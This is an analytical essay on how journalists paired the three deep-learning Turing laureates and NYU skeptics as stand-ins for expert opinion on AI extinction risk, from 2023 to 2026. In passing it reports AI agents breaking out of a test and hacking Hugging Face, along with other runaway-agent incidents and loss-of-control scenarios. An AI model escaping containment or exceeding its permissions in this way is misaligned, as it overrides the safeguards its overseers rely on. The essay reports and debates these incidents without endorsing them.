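# Turing Laureates and NYU Skeptics in the News as a Stand-in for Expert Opinion on AI Risk

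## The three Turing laureates, the NYU professors and the 2023 warnings

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, use this technique. Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have publicly warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and LeCun has dismissed the warning. Journalists who wanted to show what scientists think about the danger often set Hinton or Bengio against LeCun, and often added a skeptical professor from New York University (NYU), where LeCun also teaches. A few well-known people thus came to stand in for a field of many thousands. One can check how well they represented it, because other people have counted quotations, collected signatures, surveyed researchers and run experiments on readers.

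### The prize and the nickname

A neural network is a program in which layers of many simple units pass numbers to one another. It starts with random connections and adjusts them as it works through examples, so nobody writes its rules by hand. When Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, most of the field thought this approach was hopeless. He recalled in *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 Communications of the ACM profile of the three Turing Award winners, that people thought he was crazy. LeCun read Hinton's papers, joined his lab as a postdoctoral fellow and moved on to Bell Labs, where he and Bengio worked together in the early 1990s. The University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton* describes LeCun and Bengio as Hinton's friends and longtime collaborators.

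Hinton helped develop backpropagation, a procedure that measures the error in a network's output and passes it backward through the layers, so that each connection can be adjusted slightly to reduce the error. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which apply the same feature detector across a whole image. Bengio came up with word embeddings, which represent each word as a pattern of activity and so let a network process text. The wider field came to accept neural networks in 2012, after Hinton and two students won ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in pictures, by a large margin.

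The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced the 2018 award on 27 March 2019. The citation, which ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) reproduces, honors "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". The prize recognizes the winners' technical work and is not evidence of how well they forecast its effects on the world, a subject on which they did not differ much in 2019 anyway. In the same Communications of the ACM profile, Bengio thought human-level AI might take a very long time, LeCun said the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat, and Hinton worried about autonomous weapons, but extinction does not come up.

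Eleanor Pringle was nearly right when she wrote in Fortune in May 2023 that the trio earned the nickname "godfathers of A.I." by winning the Turing Award in 2019. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg News ran the headline *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019), and ACM (2019) titled its release "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution". But a story published a day later on the Azerbaijani site ict.az, *'Godfathers of AI' honored with Turing Award, the Nobel Prize of computing* (2019), described the three as "sometimes called" godfathers, which suggests that the phrase was in use before the prize.

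Publications also disagree about who counts as a godfather of AI. Some include a fourth, Jürgen Schmidhuber, according to StartupCafe's *A plecat de la Meta (Facebook)*, and others reserve the title for Hinton alone. Readers learn from the label that the speaker helped build the technology he is talking about, but not how many of his colleagues agree with him.

### March to May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first of the 2023 warnings was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Some 27,500 people had signed by early May. Bengio is listed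 first among the prominent signatories, and neither Hinton nor LeCun is on that list.

Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he explained that progress had sped up unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. LeCun opposed a pause. Pringle quoted him asking why anyone should "slow down the progress of knowledge and science". He favored regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research, because he thought research was how to make the technology safer.

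Hinton followed in May, leaving Google, where he had worked alongside his Toronto post, so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* cites an NPR interview in which he said he had long thought AI would need 30 to 50 years to outperform its makers, but now thought it might need only five.

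On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, whose signers want the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a "global priority", as it should treat pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no timetable or probability and proposes no policy. The statement was deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that, according to a preamble, people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and a short text might make it easier.

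Hinton and Bengio signed the AI extinction statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. It also mentions "three Turing Award winners" among the signatories. The third is Martin Hellman, a cryptographer, though readers could easily assume it is LeCun.

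More than 350 people had signed by the first day, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Goudarzi was unimpressed and asked why the people building the technology kept releasing it if they feared it so much. She quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who wrote that the "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and biased systems. Bender's objection differed from LeCun's, which was that the fear was mistaken.

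By the end of May 2023, all three had taken public positions that reporters could compare. Pringle compared them in a 31 May article that opens with all three warning the industry to slow down and mentions LeCun's refusal near the end.

### What the three do now

Hinton, who is 78, is an emeritus professor at Toronto and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He now spends much of his public time warning about AI. On 16 September 2026 he addressed a briefing that Bernie Sanders led for United States senators. WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) includes a photograph of the event. In a Guardian interview reported in Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he denied being a doomsayer and said AI might bring a wonderful future, though he also thought people might have been better off never developing it. In a new documentary he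 says his reputation makes him a spokesman, and he feels a duty to use it fully for this cause.

Bengio remains a professor at the University of Montreal. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it can go wrong, which first appeared in January 2025. The 2026 edition runs to 220 pages and draws on contributions from 100 experts, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*. It contains no specific policy recommendations. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit where he is co-president and scientific director, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero's researchers are trying to build an AI that predicts what is true without pursuing goals of its own. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026),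 they announced a mathematical argument that such a system would be safe under stated conditions.

Bengio's position has hardened. He told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that the urgent task was to stop the advance toward more capable systems that nobody is sure how to control. In October 2026 he wrote an open letter to the researchers he had trained, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In it he admits that for years he played down colleagues' arguments about danger because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, which he calls motivated reasoning.

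LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, after twelve years, to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. He is its executive chairman and Alex LeBrun its chief executive. Investors have put in more than $1 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. The company works on "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves and to plan with that knowledge. Of the three he alone is not deeply concerned about AI's risks, as Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, observes. (In the body of her article the "zero concerns" are about recent incidents with runaway AI agents; on extinction his words are that he is not worried "at all". The headline runs the two together.)

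All three have a stake in their views, though this doesn't settle who is right. LeCun's company sells an alternative to the systems the others fear, Bengio's non-profit raises money to make AI safe, and Hinton, who has the least to sell, has staked his reputation on the warning.

NYU appears in the coverage partly because the press identified LeCun as an NYU professor at the time of the prize, and partly because reporters called his colleagues there for a second opinion. NYU's researchers disagree about AI risk. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor there and a persistent critic of chatbots, signed the pause letter that LeCun rejected. NYU also has a research group on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and its members take seriously some of the dangers that others at NYU dismiss.

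### Terms, and three questions

A few terms will recur, and people often blur them.

A *proxy* is something easy to observe that people use in place of what they want to know. Readers use the three prizewinners as a proxy when they see that two of them are alarmed and conclude that most AI researchers are too.

*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI leads to human extinction, though surveys often widen the term to include a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. In CBS News' *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* (2025), Hinton gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will eventually take control from people, which may fit the wider definition but not necessarily the narrow one. *Catastrophic risk* covers very large harms from AI, with extinction as the extreme case. In Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026),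 Hinton's example is an AI attack that blacks out the electricity grid or paralyzes the financial system for a week, from which he thinks the world could recover.

Doubt also comes in two kinds. *Capability skepticism* is doubt that current methods will soon produce human-level systems. LeCun expressed it in July 2026 when he called large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. *Risk skepticism* is doubt that advanced AI would threaten humanity at all. LeCun expressed this too, in a 2019 Scientific American article in which he and a co-author argued that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do.

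A person can hold either view without the other, though they are easy to confuse because LeCun holds both. Someone can expect superhuman machines within five years and think them harmless, or think today's chatbots overrated and still want a pause, as Marcus did. LeCun's skepticism about capabilities is also narrower than it sounds, since he doubts one method and has raised a billion dollars to reach human-like AI by another.

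*False balance* is giving two positions equal coverage when experts are not evenly split. The usual example is a broadcast that gives ten minutes to a climate scientist and ten to someone who denies that people are warming the planet.

The subject involves three questions: whether researchers disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, what they disagree about, and what share of them holds each view.

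One quotation each from Hinton and LeCun is enough to show that qualified people disagree about AI risk, because both know the technology as well as anyone does and they contradict each other.

Quotations can help with the second question if the reporter prints the reasons along with the verdicts. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton likened the incident to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and expects something on the scale of Chernobyl this year or next. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the fault lay with leaky, badly designed enclosures. From these remarks a reader can work out much of the dispute, which is over whether such failures are ordinary mistakes that better engineers would prevent or early signs of a problem that grows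 with the machines' abilities.

Quotations cannot answer the third question, even when they come with reasons. A reporter could collect the same two remarks from Hinton and LeCun whether nine in ten researchers sided with Hinton or only one in ten did. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that eminent people had backed a warning of extinction, which is news about those people, not about the field as a whole. Giving Hinton and LeCun equal room is false balance only if the field is not evenly divided, and nobody can tell from the story itself whether it is.

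## How news stories paired the laureates, 2023 to 2026

This section compares eleven hand-picked stories. Nine appeared between May and November 2023, when the three laureates first took opposite sides on extinction. The other two date from September 2026, after a resignation at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put extinction back in the headlines. Most come from large outlets and a few from trade sites and newsletters. A different selection might include fewer laureate pairings, so this one doesn't show how common the practice was. A close reading can show how reporters built these stories, whose view they placed first, and whether they told readers how many researchers agreed with each speaker.

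### Three stories from May 2023

The earliest of the eleven stories has no laureate pairing. It is an Associated Press report from early May 2023, carried by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, about Hinton's warnings after he left Google. He told a conference at MIT that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not." Bengio told the AP that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though he considered himself more optimistic and doubted that announcing doom would help. LeCun appears in one sentence, which identifies him as the third winner of the prize and an employee of Meta but does not give his opinion.

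The doubts came from two other people. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the "T" in ChatGPT) and now ran an AI company called Cohere, dismissed talk of chatbots getting hold of nuclear weapons as harmful fearmongering. Hinton had invested in Cohere and had no plans to pull out. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had skipped over discrimination and hate speech, which already hurt people, to worry about "something farther off". She did not say whether the distant danger was real. Readers met four people who knew the technology and held four different positions. They did not learn how many researchers held each position, but they had little reason to think there were only two camps.

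On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. For the New York Times, Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, began with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He then wrote that Hinton and Bengio, two of the three Turing winners, had signed, and added in parentheses that LeCun "had not signed as of Tuesday." The article does not quote LeCun or report whether he disagreed with the statement, disliked its wording or had not read it, though a reader who had followed his arguments against a pause that spring could guess the reason.

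Roose's article gives unnamed skeptics a short paragraph, in which they argue that AI is still too immature to pose an existential threat and that biased or wrong answers are the nearer problem. All the figures are for the other side. More than 350 people had signed the new one-sentence statement, and more than 1,000 had signed the pause letter in March. Roose did report that the center first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and that it then spread to the AI companies, where some employees signed. A list compiled this way leaves out the people who read the statement and declined to sign.

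On the same day, the BBC described the same list as having "dozens" of supporters. *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* notes in a sentence each that Hinton and Bengio signed, without quoting them. It introduces LeCun as an NYU professor who also works at Meta and quotes him mocking the warnings. It then says that "many other experts" also found the fear unrealistic, and quotes two. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought current AI nowhere near capable enough for such disasters. Elizabeth Renieris, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said she worried more about risks closer to the present, but someone can hold that view and still think extinction possible. Because the article used "dozens" for one group and "many" for the other, readers could not tell which was larger.

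Both headlines also went further than some signers intended. Later that week, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the coverage had surprised him, because he had signed the statement but did not think AI would cause human extinction. He had read it as placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a danger to take seriously without panicking. So even the 350 signatures, the best number in either story, don't show how many people expect or fear extinction.

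### One press event in Paris

LeCun's most quoted phrase of 2023 is "preposterously ridiculous", his description of the idea that AI threatens humanity. He used it around an event that Meta, then his employer, held in Paris on 13 June to present its work. Kahn, who attended, wrote about the event the next day in his Fortune newsletter, in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (2023). Mogg's *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*, on the consumer technology site Digital Trends, credited the phrase to an interview that LeCun gave the BBC at the event. By July, an ABC News story, an extract of which is reprinted in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), had him saying it to MIT Technology Review. All of these attributions may be correct, since LeCun may have spoken to several reporters.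 But a reader who saw the phrase in three places was seeing one man's opinion, given on one trip to an event that his employer had arranged.

Mogg's article is a plain example of a laureate pairing. He quoted LeCun from that week and took Hinton and Bengio from earlier interviews, so the three were not answering one another. Hinton's line came from CBS, where the interviewer asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity and he replied, "That's not inconceivable." The three reached starkly different conclusions, as Mogg said, but his quotations also show a good deal of agreement. Bengio said that today's systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk. LeCun granted that machines would undoubtedly surpass human intelligence, in years if not decades. The body of the article shows that they disagreed about whether people would still be in control when that happened.

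In Fortune, Taylor (2023), *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, began with a poll taken at a Yale summit for chief executives, where 42% of 119 respondents said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. She then turned to LeCun under a subheading about a godfather of AI who "begs to differ". She described the alarm of the other two godfathers, Hinton and Bengio, in about a sentence each.

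This is the only one of the eleven stories with a percentage for how opinion divides, and the opinion belongs to executives. The respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, who have no special knowledge of whether a machine smarter than people would stay under control. The headline also gave the minority view. Taylor reported that 58% had said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". LeCun therefore agreed with most of the chief executives and disagreed with about fifty of them. A reader who remembers only "almost half", next to the name of one scientist, might well suppose that LeCun was an outlier among experts, but a poll of executives can't show whether he was.

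### What LeCun said his colleagues think

Twice in 2023, LeCun made a claim about what AI researchers in general believed, and reporters repeated it.

The first claim is LeCun's, quoted in the BBC's story of 30 May, that the most common reaction of AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom is face palming." Accounts differ on where he said it. The BBC reported it as a tweet and linked to it. International Business Times' *AI pioneers claim AI could bring about the extinction of humanity* also says he tweeted it, earlier in May. But CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a page from a British Christian charity, says he told the BBC. The BBC's account is almost certainly right, since the BBC would know if he had said it to its reporters. CARE's version turns a jibe on social media into a statement to a national broadcaster. If International Business Times has the date right, LeCun was not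 reacting to the CAIS statement, though the BBC's story gives that impression by placing the quotation straight after the names of the signers.

LeCun's tweet claimed that face palming was the most common response to the warnings in the profession, but he gave no count. He may have been describing the people he talks to, who included many researchers at Meta and NYU and had some reason to share his outlook, or at least to join him in dismissing the warnings. "Most common" is also weaker than "most". If researchers reacted in five or six different ways, face palming could be the most common reaction even if only a third of them responded that way.

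In an October 2023 Facebook post, he made a stronger claim. VentureBeat reported that he called on the field's "silent majority", the scientists and engineers who trust AI to be powerful and reliable, to make themselves heard. *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, in the Canadian newsletter The Peak, describes the same post as asking experts who don't believe in AI extinction threats to speak up. These descriptions cover different people. The head of OpenAI, for example, presumably believes in the power of AI, but he signed the extinction statement. The Peak also leaves out the claim that these people are a majority, which was the part of the post that most needed checking.

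LeCun's claim that a silent majority agrees with him is hard to check. Researchers who say nothing about extinction may agree with him, may never have thought about it, or may side with Bengio and prefer not to argue with Meta's head of AI research on his own Facebook page. LeCun's appeal drew more than 150 comments, many from well-known people in the field, but the VentureBeat story has no tally of which side they took. The one commenter singled out in the story, Jason Eisner, a Johns Hopkins professor who also directed research at Microsoft Semantic Machines, backed Bengio, though a single comment is little evidence either way. Bengio had compared letting anyone download powerful AI systems to handing out weapons.

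Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose in May that people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many colleagues would admit to concern in private. He and LeCun, five months apart, both claimed the support of researchers who were keeping quiet, but for opposite sides. Both may have been honestly reporting what they heard, since worried people confide in the director of a safety center and people who are tired of the subject probably complain to LeCun.

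### The quarrel of late October 2023

At the end of the month, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some of AI's risks to bring on strict regulation and shut out competitors. In a reply on X, which DailyAI dated to 31 October, LeCun said that at least one big company, meaning Meta, was not lying about existential risk. He then said he thought some of the industry's leaders were sincerely worried but mistaken.

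A second report from VentureBeat sorted the participants into two pairs, with Hinton and Bengio highly concerned and LeCun and Ng calling the concern overblown or even a conspiracy theory. It noted that a year earlier Hinton and LeCun had been allies, both pushing back in interviews against Gary Marcus and others who said that deep learning had hit a wall. It also noted that just the week before, Hinton and Bengio had joined 22 other academics and experts in a paper asking companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The reporter therefore had 24 names on one side and two on the other, but the report presented the debate as two against two. The paper wasn't a poll of the field either, but the even split only reflected how many famous people on each side happened to be posting that week.

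Two days later Bengio gave an interview for Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). Of the nine stories from 2023, this one makes the best use of the pairing, because the reporter had Bengio respond to LeCun's actual claims. Bengio said that LeCun could not know AI was harmless, because nobody does, and that denying the danger without strong evidence was itself dangerous. He accepted LeCun's timetable of a few years to a few decades for human-level AI. LeCun complained that scaremongering would leave a few companies in control of AI, and Bengio named the concentration of power as his own second-biggest worry. Their quarrel was therefore a narrow one, over who has to prove what while the evidence is missing.

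The article then ended its discussion by predicting that "AI's leading lights" are unlikely to reach a consensus soon. The Peak ended similarly, saying that "the experts" have wildly varying levels of faith in people's ability to handle the threat. That newsletter item relied on the views of three men, two of whom agreed. VentureBeat's first report was more careful. It concluded only that there is considerable disagreement "even among the most esteemed researchers", and an open dispute between two such researchers is enough to support that.

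### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers who try to sound sensible in the press express fear in private. X counted more than 100 million views of the posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

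Coxon's claim is the reverse of LeCun's claim about a silent majority. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who soon added that the more senior the employee, the greater the concern. That would be interesting if someone measured it, but Marks was generalizing about the people he works with. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was too relaxed about danger, so one would expect the company's staff to be worried.

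In the first days, reporters mostly left out skeptics. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from 9 September, gives the views of Coxon, Hubinger, Hinton, Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, but of nobody who disagrees with them. Hinton, whose departure from Google was the main story in May 2023, gets half a sentence. The reporter gave Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, but Hinton had given CBS News that range for a loss of control. Zeteo's article the next day lists nine experts who think AI could kill everyone. In Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Ghaffary reported that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition in late July for a mechanism to slow development. Ghaffary also wrote that people have often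 dismissed such predictions as marketing, but didn't name anyone who had.

Leaving out the doubters avoids false balance, but readers may then assume that six or nine alarmed people speak for the whole profession. The BBC did include doubters, interviewing people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and the Albanian news site Mesazhi retold the story at length. Some answered with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated, citing a lack of detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that end in people's deaths.

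Rishub Jain, the third interviewee, comes across as a skeptic in a story about people who doubt the extinction warnings, but he founded a company this summer that does AI safety research. He previously spent seven years at DeepMind. He explained the mockery partly by saying that the warnings are old and that employees of AI companies had not woken up the previous week realizing that AI would kill everyone. His remark leaves open whether they had believed it for years. He also listed dangers he thinks need preventing, such as hackers getting around a model's safeguards.

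The BBC established that Coxon's "the people building AI" was too broad, since some of them think he is wrong. A few interviews were enough to show this, but it would have taken a survey to find out whether the scoffers are a tenth of the staff or nine tenths.

### Executives in the skeptic's place

By mid-September 2026, news outlets were publishing guides to the dispute. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), in Hong Kong's The Standard, sorts the participants into people who fear AI, people who want to build it faster and a cautious middle. Africanews ran the same text on 15 September as *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a headline apparently meant for another story. The text lists Amodei first among the worried, then describes Hinton and Bengio, in the past tense, as the scientists who led the warnings in the months after ChatGPT appeared. The opposing camp begins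 with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, followed by Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. LeCun appears after all of them, in a sentence that begins "Also worth noting is Yann LeCun".

Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), published in thirteen languages, pairs Amodei with Huang in the summary beneath its headline, where Amodei warns that AI could wipe out humanity and Huang calls it nonsense. *Doomers contro boosters, lo scontro sul futuro dell'IA* (2026), published a day later by the Italian news agency AGI, names Donald Trump, Huang, Sacks and Andreessen as the leading boosters. Judging by these two stories, Huang had replaced LeCun as the person quoted to dismiss the warnings.

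In 2026, reporters still turned to LeCun when they wanted a skeptical scientist. In May, Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) cast the chief executives as the alarmists, warning of lost jobs and existential risk, and LeCun as the scientist who disagreed. Fortune (2026) repeated his advice from the interview, "Don't listen to CEOs", which he gave because they have an interest in talking up the power of what they sell. After the summer's incidents with runaway agents, LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried about extinction at all.

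The subject of the guides had also changed. In May 2023 the question was whether AI endangers humanity, and scientists were the obvious people to ask. By September 2026 it was whether governments should slow the companies down, which executives, investors and politicians fight over. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) shows this shift and describes several factions instead of two. It names Huang as a leading voice against a slowdown and for light regulation. It also describes Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as founders of a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want regulation. Andreessen had already published an essay in 2023 arguing that fears of existential risk were overblown, so reporters who wanted a businessman to answer Hinton could have quoted him then.

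The case is weaker for Mark Zuckerberg. TechCentral.ie reported that he had attended a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina a few weeks earlier, along with Huang, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, where the American government urged other countries not to regulate AI. But Altman has said that the bad case is "lights-out for all of us", and Musk has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%, so attending the meeting doesn't show that Zuckerberg thinks the danger is unreal.

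LeCun is a doubtful proxy for AI researchers, but he is one of them, while Huang runs the company that sells them their chips. If Huang does replace LeCun in the public's mind, a reader who sees Huang opposite Amodei will learn what two chief executives want and could easily mistake their disagreement for a division among scientists.

### The eleven stories side by side

| Story | Warning | Doubting | Whose view comes first | Figures in the story |
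|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, in TRT World, early May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio | Gomez, Mitchell; LeCun named without a view | Warning | None on opinion |
| Roose, New York Times, 30 May 2023 | Hendrycks, Altman; Hinton and Bengio as signers | Unnamed skeptics; LeCun as a non-signer | Warning | More than 350 signers |
| BBC, 30 May 2023 | Hendrycks; Hinton and Bengio as signers | LeCun, Narayanan, Renieris | Warning | "Dozens" of supporters, "many" doubters |
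| Mogg, Digital Trends, June 2023 | Hinton, Bengio | LeCun | Doubting | None on opinion |
| Taylor, Fortune, 15 June 2023 | 42% of the chief executives, Musk, Altman, Hinton, Bengio | LeCun; 58% of the chief executives | Warning | Poll of 119 chief executives; 1,100 signers of the pause letter |
| VentureBeat, October 2023 | Bengio, Eisner | LeCun | Doubting | LeCun's "silent majority" |
| The Peak, October 2023 | Bengio, Hinton | LeCun | Warning | None on opinion |
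| VentureBeat, about 31 October 2023 | Hinton, Bengio | LeCun, Ng | Warning | 24 authors of a policy paper |
| Business Insider, 2 November 2023 | Bengio, Hinton | LeCun, Ng | Warning | None on opinion |
| Axios, 9 September 2026 | Coxon, Hubinger, Hinton, Musk, Amodei, Christiano | Nobody | Warning | Individuals' own odds of catastrophe |
| BBC, as retold by Mesazhi, September 2026 | Coxon | Jain, Fraser, a former OpenAI employee | Doubting | More than 100 signers of a letter on outside evaluators |

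None of the eleven stories includes the share of AI researchers on either side. Their figures are counts of signatures, executives' answers, and a few individuals' personal probability estimates.

The warning comes first in eight of the stories. The order reflects what was news, not a bias toward alarm. When someone issues a warning, the reporter leads with it and then looks for a reply. The three stories that put doubt first were reporting on doubters: LeCun in Paris, LeCun on Facebook and the skeptical staff whom the BBC tracked down.

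The ratio of doubters to worriers also varied by accident, depending on who had posted recently and who answered reporters' calls. Readers of Digital Trends saw one doubter and two worriers in June 2023, while readers of VentureBeat or Business Insider saw two of each a few months later. Nothing suggests that the profession changed its mind between June and November, and the three laureates certainly didn't.

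Some editors do print a count. In October 2025 The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk and reported that three out of five said no. Five people are too few to show how opinion divides across the field. If the editors had drawn names at random from a field in which 70% of experts would say yes, at least three of the five would still say no about one time in six. The usual 95% confidence interval for three noes out of five runs from about 15% to 95% of experts saying no. Editors also don't draw names at random. They ask academics who are willing to write about this subject on deadline. "Three out of five" fits in a headline, but the method can't support that precision. The format's main merit is that it gets reasons from people who are not celebrities.

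### Why reporters pair people

The journalist's case for the laureate pairing is better than its critics tend to allow.

Pairing the laureates is quick, whereas no reporter can survey a profession in an afternoon. Roose's story ran on the day the CAIS statement came out, and the late-October report in VentureBeat draws largely on public posts on X. The disagreement is also real. LeCun was already contradicting Hinton and Bengio daily and by name, without being invited to. A reporter who covered the statement without mentioning that the third laureate thought it nonsense would have left out something readers would want to know.

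The two sides also have equal standing, unlike those in climate coverage, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the same prize for the same body of work. Most reporters cannot judge the argument, and they have no reason to prefer one laureate over another based on credentials.

All this justifies quoting LeCun, but it doesn't justify going on, as stories often do, to say that "the experts are divided" when the evidence is only that these men disagree. Taylor opened with such a claim before quoting any researcher. A reporter in 2023 could easily have done better, because the research group AI Impacts had surveyed machine-learning researchers about these risks the year before. None of the nine stories from that year gives the survey's result, though any of them had room for a clause reporting it, with a caveat about who had answered.

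## The NYU skeptics and what each of them doubted

Reporters who wanted a skeptical scientist besides LeCun in 2023 could find several around his own university, NYU. Kyunghyun Cho and Julian Togelius taught there, Gary Marcus was an emeritus professor, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had begun there. All of them publicly criticized the extinction warnings that year. They doubted different things, and Marcus and Togelius wanted opposite things from governments, though a reader of several of these stories could reasonably have seen NYU as the center of the opposition.

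### LeCun: if it isn't safe, don't build it

LeCun gave reasons for his doubts at Meta's Paris event in June 2023, though most people remember only the words "preposterously ridiculous". According to Taylor, he thought machines smarter than people were many years away and trusted experts to keep them safe. He called the fear of a takeover a projection of human nature onto machines. Any such system would run in a data center with an off switch, he said, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." He compared people who worried to someone asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered before the turbojet was invented, but engineers later made it extremely reliable.

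In 2024 the Wall Street Journal asked Yann LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he called the idea "complete B.S." The reasons TechSpot repeated from the interview are about large language models, which he thinks lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. These are reasons to be skeptical of AI's capabilities, but the Journal had asked about risk. They may help predict when human-level AI will come, but they are very little evidence about whether it will be safe.

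His view has hardly changed since. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean news site inews24, covered a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026 where LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. He still compared AI to aircraft, claiming that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He also gave an argument that does bear on risk, which is that AI improves gradually and in many fields separately, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and dominate people. Evidence could in principle settle that claim, because it is about the speed and shape of progress.

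"You just don't build it" is harder to defend. It assumes that builders will notice a danger in time, and that if one company stops, its competitors will too. LeCun's remarks from 2026 count against the first assumption. In a lecture at Brown, he complained that everybody in AI was talking about systems that take actions in the world, although almost none of those systems could predict the results of their actions (Brown University, 2026). He thought this might be dangerous. In October he told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. So people do build things that LeCun considers unsafe. He could reply that early jet engines also failed and engineers learned from the failures. But Hinton and Bengio fear that a system smarter than its makers might not leave anyone a second attempt.

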